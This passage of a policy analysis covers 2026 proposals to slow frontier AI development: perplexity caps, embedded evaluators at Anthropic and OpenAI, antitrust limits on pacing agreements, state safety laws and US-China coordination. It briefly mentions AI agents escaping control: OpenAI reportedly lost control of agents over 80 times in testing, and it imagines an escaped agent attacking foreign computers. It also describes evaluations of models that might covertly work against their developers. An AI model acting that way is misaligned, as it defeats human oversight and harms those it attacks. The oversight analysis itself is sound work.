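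Developers could also agree on a limit in advance. Pachocki proposes that they commit not to pass certain levels of perplexity until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A slowdown would then appear as a pause at the agreed level. Altman supported the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

Pachocki acknowledges that companies test their models on different texts, which makes their scores hard to compare. He also acknowledges that perplexity misses some large improvements, including those that come from letting a model reason step by step before answering. A company could therefore stop at the agreed level and keep making its models more capable in other ways. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

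Even so, perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power alone, because a company under a fixed limit on chips could still speed up by using them more efficiently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better guide because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains.

OpenAI said it had hesitated to publish the scores because they would show competitors where it stood. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such information can make a race more dangerous if it reveals that the leaders are nearly level. OpenAI judged that common safety measures were urgent enough to justify the risk of publishing.

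### Cheap talk, costly signals and binding commitments

A company that secretly meant to race would have been willing to say most of what executives said in 2026, but unwilling to do some of what their companies did. The table shows which acts such a company would have been unwilling to copy.

| Act | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's and Amodei's early remarks | Cheap talk | They depended on conditions that neither could bring about alone |
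| *Pacing the Frontier* | Cheap talk by the companies that endorsed it | It required no company to slow down |
| Musk's and Hassabis's September replies | Cheap talk | They contained no commitment |
| Promises to admit embedded evaluators | Potentially a costly signal | A racing company would risk exposure if the access was wide enough |
| OpenAI's pauses | Weak costly signal | They cost time, but OpenAI also needed to fix its own security |
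| OpenAI's delayed share offering | Weak costly signal | It did not restrict training |
| OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores | Weak costly signal | It helped rivals, but they could not check the figures |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Costly signal, if November was the real starting date | It gave up time in a close race |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Weak costly signal | It gave up sales but not internal use |
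| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Weak costly signal | It was short, and older models could continue the work |
| OpenAI's proposals for common limits | Cheap talk | They did not bind OpenAI before others agreed |

None of these acts is a binding commitment to slow down, and the companies can reverse every item in the table without penalty. Amodei describes Anthropic's November measures as first steps that he hopes to formalise, and calls the 14-day wait an experiment. Even the agreement that several of the companies signed with President Trump leaves them to police themselves.

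Anthropic's statement about its threshold is unusual because it appeared in a filing to securities regulators. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in such filings, so the statement deserves more trust than a social media post. But it described Anthropic's progress and included no commitment about the company's future speed.

The promises to admit evaluators could be the most informative, but their value depends on what the evaluators can see. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have both already given evaluators somewhat less than full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

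### Motives and self-interest

On the night of 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its leading firms shape rules for their own benefit.

Sceptics had reason to be suspicious of the timing, because the executives spoke less than two months before the congressional elections, when politicians of both parties were looking for ways to restrain AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

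Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers saw Amodei's essay as marketing for the sale, since a warning about AI's power also advertises that power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. A shared slowdown would tend to protect the leader's position.

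Some companies have also worked against rules that would bind them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. These efforts are better evidence of self-interest than the timing of an essay, because they show how a company acted when lawmakers proposed to restrain it.

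Defenders of the statements reply that many of the people involved plainly believe what they say. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July statement, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knew was sincere. He suspected that some critics assumed hidden motives because they found it disturbing to think that people inside the companies were truly alarmed. His testimony is useful evidence about employees but weaker evidence about chief executives, who have far more money and power at stake.

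Anthropic's later conduct partly answers Sacks's criticism. It announced its training delay on 30 November, after the elections and 11 days after its shares began trading, which was too late to influence either. Some of Amodei's proposals would also be odd choices for a company that wanted easy rules or saw federal regulation mainly as a shield against liability. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and he says obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over the harm it causes.

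The companies can still be accused of regulatory capture, because heavy requirements may be easier for a rich company to meet than for a new one. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who had opposed the 2023 pause, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would be agreeing on the limits for everyone. But a company that only wanted to hold back its competitors would have had little reason to delay its own training first.

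Karpf's main objection is that an executive's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be fully aligned. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he allows that Amodei's fear may be real, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share offering. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. He argues that bank supervisors influence a bank's behaviour because the government can impose serious penalties when the bank ignores them.

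## How company pledges can be checked and enforced

A company deciding whether to slow down needs to know whether its rivals are slowing down too, and it needs them to lose something if they cheat. By late 2026, outside evaluators were starting work inside two frontier developers, and three American states had passed laws on frontier safety. But none of those laws limited how fast a company could develop AI, and competition law made it risky for rivals to agree on a limit themselves.

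### What an outsider would need to see

Four things would help show whether a company was pacing: how much computing power it devotes to capability research, which training runs it starts, how capable its unreleased models are, and how much of its research AI does. Each is misleading alone. Total chip use is a poor guide because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate text, which looks a lot like serving customers. A count of training runs misses gains from better methods. A single test of an unreleased model shows how capable it is but not how fast the company reached that level. And a company whose AI does more of the research each month can speed up without adding chips or staff.

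METR gathered some of this evidence from several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also supplied private information about how it used AI internally and how fast it was progressing, but controlled which of it METR could publish. METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a company has released anything. This timing suits a check on pace, because a racing company would build its lead in unreleased models that its rivals could not see.

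### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists three exclusions: customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but tries to share it when the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague.

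Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly disagree with them. Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish.

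OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second, broader assessment is not yet settled |
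| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some findings |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

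Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. The assessors cannot read Slack, where employees talk to one another. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can freely discuss substantive matters only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

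OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It presents the arrangements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump and six AI companies signed the accord in September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

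Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. For a rival, this is the biggest gap, and there is correspondingly little evidence on pace.

| Evidence of pace | At Anthropic | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for capability research | METR may see some of it, but Anthropic treats such details as trade secrets | No assessor has the task of measuring it |
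| Training runs | METR has broad access, except to model architecture | METR can study one large run |
| Unreleased models | METR has broad access | Apollo and Transluce can test selected models |
| Research done by AI | METR has estimated how much AI is speeding up progress, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence | No assessor has the task of measuring it |

### The comparison with bank examiners

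Anthropic accepts that Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors is imperfect. Karpf emphasises the difference in their power to punish, but the two arrangements also differ in other ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Resident examiners at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | Anthropic | OpenAI | A government agency |
| What can they see? | Most of what an internal risk team sees | What each agreed task requires | Any of the bank's books and records |
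| What can they publish? | Their findings, with narrow redactions | Most findings, with redactions and possible delays | Almost nothing, because examination reports are confidential |
| What if the company refuses to cooperate? | They can object publicly | They can object publicly, within the terms of their agreements | The agency can issue binding orders and fines |

METR has one advantage over an examiner in being free to publish. A rival would learn nothing directly from a confidential examination, however thorough, and would have to trust the government to act on the findings.

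METR's team of six is also tiny by banking standards. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that big banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. A small team could check a pledge on speed more easily than a general promise of safety, because it could concentrate on a few records, such as those showing how chips are allocated.

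### Are the evaluators too close to the companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said in an Associated Press report that such auditing will remain "company-controlled" until companies make their commitments firm and public. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

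Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised its terms, saying they made it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had asked colleagues why OpenAI was still haggling with auditors over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

The reply is that evaluators would see very little without a relationship to the company, and that rules can protect their independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should have little need for fees from the companies it examines.

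METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is better evidence than either side's arguments. METR was independent enough to publish the estimate even though it was awkward for a company calling for a slower pace. But Anthropic still had enough control to redact much of the evidence, which stopped outsiders from checking the estimate.

Companies have secrets to protect. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Since METR now works inside two direct rivals, a leak could give one company the other's methods. Anthropic therefore requires the METR team to keep its work separate even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

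The same position could make METR useful as a referee. It could tell each company only whether the other had stayed within an agreed limit, without revealing how capable the other's models were. This would avoid the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams take more risks once they learn they are equally capable. But the companies would first have to agree on a limit, and that agreement might be illegal.

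### Why an agreement to slow down may break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means a court condemns them without examining their effects. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists agreements to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids and restrict output. Executives can go to prison for such agreements, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

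Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff has to show substantial harm to competition. The companies can respond by showing a benefit to competition, such as a better product, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved that benefit in a less harmful way. Courts also apply this test to an *ancillary restraint*, a limit that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs to work.

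AI companies compete largely by improving their models, so an agreement to improve them more slowly resembles an agreement to produce less. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, compares this to a European case about car emissions. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The companies had agreed to limit how good a technology would become, rather than to fix prices or the number of cars.

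Good intentions may not protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Amodei's case for pacing, that competition pushes companies to build AI faster than they can make it safe, is uncomfortably close to the engineers' defence.

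Within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through their public statements on 12 September, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

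To win, the plaintiffs must prove that an agreement existed. That will be hard, because Musk and Hassabis promised nothing and Altman promised only to admit evaluators. The September statements are so vague that they are nearly useless to a rival, but the same vagueness protects the companies in court. Rivals would find a statement such as "we will cut our training by half if you do" far more credible, but it would also give the plaintiffs far better evidence.

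### Shared tests, release standards and training caps

The legal risk grows as an agreement comes closer to setting the companies' speed.

Shared safety tests are the easiest to defend under antitrust law. Companies could exchange test methods, incident reports and warnings about flaws while each decided for itself what to build and when. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats that statement as a model for sharing information about vulnerabilities in AI. The companies would still have to avoid sharing release dates and training plans.

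A common release standard is harder to judge. Companies might agree, for example, that any model able to break into software above a certain success rate should pass safety tests before release. Courts usually assess product standards under the rule of reason, and this one could make models more trustworthy for customers. It would be easier to defend if outside experts wrote it, small developers could afford to meet it, and each company could still decide when to release. If the companies also promised one another to hold back any model that failed, a court might view that as an agreement to delay products.

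An agreed cap on training carries the most antitrust risk. Pachocki's proposal that developers stop together at a certain level of perplexity would be such a cap, as would a shared limit on computing power. Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classes as a bare restriction on output. Companies could argue that courts should use the rule of reason because judges have no experience of such caps. They could also argue that computing power is an input, so limiting it need not mean selling less. Even under the rule of reason, they would have to show that the cap benefits competition, and greater safety from slower development is not obviously such a benefit.

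So the law most readily allows the kinds of cooperation that would do least to slow a race. Shared tests may reduce the harm from racing, but a company can pass them all and still develop AI as fast as it can.

### Waivers, review letters and exemptions

Amodei wants the government to mediate talks between companies or at least permit them. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports Altman's reply that OpenAI does not need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" before it starts building confidence in its safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

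The two positions are compatible. Altman is right that companies can test models, admit evaluators and share warnings under existing law, but Amodei also wants limits on the rate of progress, which the law makes risky. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

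Antitrust enforcers have been wary of an exemption. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he was open to "creative solutions" but had to crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought regulation and an exemption at the same time. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing laws were sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the antitrust division, also suggested that current law could accommodate safety work, but he offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and his department was considering new guidance.

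Many lawyers outside government take a similar view. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. It is harder to say whether a coordinated slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts about this in November, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

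Companies that want more certainty have several options:

- They can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter* stating whether it would sue. A favourable letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, though a court may find it persuasive.
- They can register a joint research project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This guarantees the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, but it was not designed for an agreement to do less research.
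- They can ask Congress for an exemption. Only a statute can create one, and its protection would reach private lawsuits too.
- They can lobby together for a legal limit on training. The courts have long protected joint petitions to government, even when competitors would benefit from the law they want.

Companies also lack general guidance, because the Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, criticises that decision in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The two agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in 2026. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) urges them to clarify how the rule of reason and ancillary restraints work. Clarifying this would help companies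 designing a release standard more than those planning a cap.

If Congress imposed a cap, the companies would not need to agree on one. Each would be legally required to comply, so none would have to rely on its rivals' promises.

### State laws that enforce safety policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making a company's own promises binding. A developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

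That maximum is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company the framework rule covers. In the earlier two-country model, a fine changes the decision to race only if it is large compared with the value of better odds of winning. For a frontier developer, that value could be many billions of dollars.

A developer can also rewrite its framework. It must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it, so a promise may stop applying before rivals learn of the change. The enforceable document also doesn't have to include the company's most ambitious promises. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

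New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds mandatory annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, calls it the first state law to require such audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could matter more to a rival than the fines, because a company cannot end a compulsory audit when the findings become inconvenient.

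None of the three laws limits how fast developers can advance AI. A developer can double its computing power or hand all its research to AI, provided it publishes what the laws require, reports its incidents and follows its own framework. If a framework included a limit on speed, California could enforce that limit until the company removed it.

Older laws may have more force. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging among other things that its safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI responded that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that it had since strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

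The suit relies on California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which would come to only $200,000 each if a court counted 80 violations. It also wants the court to take away profits from the alleged misconduct and order OpenAI to change its practices. Such an order could restrict how OpenAI trains and tests its models, but it would not bind OpenAI's rivals. No court has ruled on the claims. A victory for California would make it more expensive to break safety promises, which might lead companies to make fewer of them.

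## Coordination between the United States and China

No American law would bind Chinese developers, so the United States has to decide how far it can slow down alone and what it could get China to agree to. Courts and embedded evaluators are the main ways of holding an American company to its word, but neither has a counterpart between the two governments.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

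The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". According to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, the editorial accused him of trying to curb Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance. The accusation had some basis, because Amodei also asked Washington to tighten chip export controls and crack down on *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a rival's. But the editorial accepted part of his premise, warning that excluding China would increase the risk that people lose control of AI.

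Xi Jinping's proposals concern institutions more than speed. He has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, which Chinese officials describe as a way for countries to innovate together. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that 29 countries had signed the founding agreement by the end of July 2026. The United States leads a separate group, Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories and aims to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. At the United Nations' first global dialogue on AI governance in July, a White House adviser stressed adoption and economic growth.

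The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, Bill Bishop proposes building on these steps with quarterly talks about dangers that neither country can fully guard against alone.

Xi visited Washington in late September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. The White House described the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it announces a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. It also announces a hotline, or "bilateral communication channel",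 for AI incidents.

China's foreign ministry confirmed the hotline and the November dialogue in a statement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Neither government announced any limit on AI development.

Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi was more cautious. *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

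### Which game are the two governments playing?

Trump's position looks most like deadlock. A president who saw a prisoner's dilemma would want an agreement that bound both sides, and Trump has shown no interest in one. But he may doubt that anyone could enforce it, in which case his refusal is weak evidence of whether he would prefer joint pacing.

China's preferences are harder to infer. Xi's remarks are consistent with an assurance game, but in almost any game the country that is behind benefits if the leading country slows down. China would have reason to call for shared control of AI whether it planned to slow down or to catch up. An offer to limit its own developers would be more informative, and Beijing did not announce one at the summit.

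The hotline would be useful in every one of these games, so it does not settle the question either. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could explain that it had not ordered the attack. Even two governments determined to race would want to avoid an accidental war. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the working-level talks and crisis channels as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thượng đỉnh Mỹ*.

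### Chip controls

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China show how hard it is for either side to appear harmless. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips was the most important factor in China's progress that the United States could control. Amodei argues that the controls help make pacing possible, since a larger lead gives American companies more time to be careful. But the United States would want the same controls if it planned to dominate China, so Beijing cannot tell from them whether the aim is caution or dominance.

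International relations scholars call this a *security dilemma*. A step that one state takes to protect itself makes another less secure, and neither can prove that its intentions are defensive.

| Move | Stated purpose | How the other side can read it |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | To protect democracies and leave them time for safety | An attempt to keep China permanently behind |
| Amodei's call for pacing | To let safety work catch up | A plan to slow China and protect American companies |
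| The World AI Cooperation Organization | To widen access to AI and share innovation | A bid to write the world's rules in Shanghai |
| Xi's appeal for human control | To manage a danger both countries face | An attempt to slow the leader down |

Washington's chip policy has not been consistent. At Davos in January, Amodei attacked Trump's decision to let American companies sell some advanced chips to China. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) recounts the dispute from Trump's side. Trump has been less strict about chips than Amodei, but he is much more opposed to slowing down AI development.

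In his November essay, Amodei still wants to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks China will reject any agreement that keeps it in second place forever. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling Chinese AI to get a deal in which both countries slow down. On this approach, export controls are most useful for bargaining, so Washington must be willing to ease them if China accepts.

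*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, uses the model by Roussel and colleagues to make a related criticism. Amodei's plan resembles the case in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake. In that model, the follower stops sprinting once it expects a loss of control to do more harm, and cutting its chip supply does not make it stop. Evidence about accidents could therefore do more than chip controls to persuade China to slow down. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

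### How far can the United States slow down alone?

Amodei claims that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" (quoted in Bauschard, *The Race to What?*, 2026). Chinese developers might be less careful, and even if they avoided accidents, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and drops to half speed, while Chinese developers keep their present speed regardless. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so China catches up after a year.

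| American speed | Months until China draws level, from a 6-month lead | From a 12-month lead | From an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the present speed | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Half | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| None (a full pause) | 6 | 12 | 18 |

In every row, the United States has given up the same amount of progress by the time China catches up. If it started with a six-month lead, it ends up six months behind where it would have been at full speed. A gentler slowdown spreads the delay over a longer period but does not make it larger.

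Estimates of the US lead over China vary, partly because the people making them defend different policies. Chhabra put it at six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November that it was rarely more than six to twelve months. Trump told reporters at the end of the summit that it was at least a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates how far behind China would be if it could not learn from American work.

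| Source | Lead now | Lead if China could not copy or follow |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 months | 13 to 14 months |
| Chhabra | 6 to 9 months | About 18 months, without distillation |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | – |
| Trump | 12 to 18 months; "some people say two years" | – |

By Amodei's rule, a lead of six to twelve months may be too short for the extra year or two he wants for safety research, which explains why he wants to both slow development and widen the lead. If Congress imposed the longest wait he proposes for new models, 90 days, and research stopped completely during each wait, two models would use up a six-month lead. The lead would actually shrink by less, because companies could continue research with older models.

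### Would China keep going at the same speed?

The rule assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's. But Chinese developers train on the output of American models, copy methods that Americans have already tested, and may steal secrets. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. If the leader slows down, the follower has less to gain from staying close.

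Suppose China slowed to three quarters of its present speed when the United States slowed to half. A six-month American lead would then last two years, instead of the one year it would last if China didn't slow down, and the United States would have delayed its own progress by twelve months in total. ChinaTalk gives a similar example for releases. If following American work speeds China up by about six months, and American companies hold back their models for six extra months, Chinese companies lose about as much from having less new material to learn from as they would have gained from the delay.

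mtslive's *America First* observes that the same people sometimes blame distillation for China's progress and also say that the United States cannot slow down alone. These claims are in tension, because if China depends heavily on American models, it should find it hard to overtake them.

Computing power is another reason to think the US lead is more secure than it looks. As AI does more of the research, adding chips becomes more like adding researchers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. On that estimate, it could leave two thirds of its computing power idle and still have three times as much as China. A UN scientific panel gives a smaller ratio of five to one, with 75 per cent of the power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

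Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. If five American companies split a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have an advantage of less than two to one over a single Chinese project. On the UN panel's figures, none would have an advantage. Smuggled chips or better Chinese ones would also shrink the gap.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without losing its lead or waiting for China. This seems right for a modest slowdown, particularly one that delays releases. It is less certain for a pause of a year or more, because nobody has observed how fast Chinese developers would progress without an American leader to follow.

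A larger lead would bring its own dangers. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. He also objects to measuring power by how many months ahead a country's models are, since China could be behind on the best models but ahead in putting AI into factories, vehicles and drones.

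### Amodei's ladder of agreements

Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause. He had hoped that Trump and Xi would agree on the weapons ban in September. In remarks quoted in A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), he called a speed limit "very difficult" because both countries have military reasons to press on. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he considers an agreed global pause unlikely.

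The table sets three of these agreements beside the hotline.

| Agreement | What each side gives up | What each side must be able to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline for incidents | Some secrecy about accidents | Very little, since each gains from being warned |
| Ban on AI-made biological weapons | A weapon that could spread back to its own people | Secret laboratories, and how people use AI |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Military and commercial progress | How much research AI does, and how fast it improves |
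| Full pause | All progress at the frontier | Every large training run, including secret ones |

Each agreement above the hotline requires the countries to give up more, which makes cheating more tempting and inspection more important. A speed limit may still be harder to verify than a pause, because inspectors would have to judge whether legal training is going too fast, rather than only find out whether anyone is training a large model.

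Amodei's precedent for the speed limit is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites can count missiles but cannot measure a rate of self-improvement. From outside, a data centre training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. The newspaper cites the 1963 test ban as an example of how verification shapes treaties. The ban covered nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, which were those in the air, in space and under water, and left out underground tests because they could not be detected that way.

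The weapons ban, by contrast, would be the easiest of Amodei's agreements to sign, because neither government would gain much from an epidemic it could not control, but it would be very hard to verify. It could still be worthwhile if its main effect were to make both governments police their own companies and keep terrorists from getting help with such weapons, which each government has reason to do anyway.

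### A treaty to halt dangerous development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to skip smaller steps and start with the most ambitious form of coordination. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would create a coalition led by the United States and China and halt progress towards superintelligence until development could continue safely. People could keep using existing AI.

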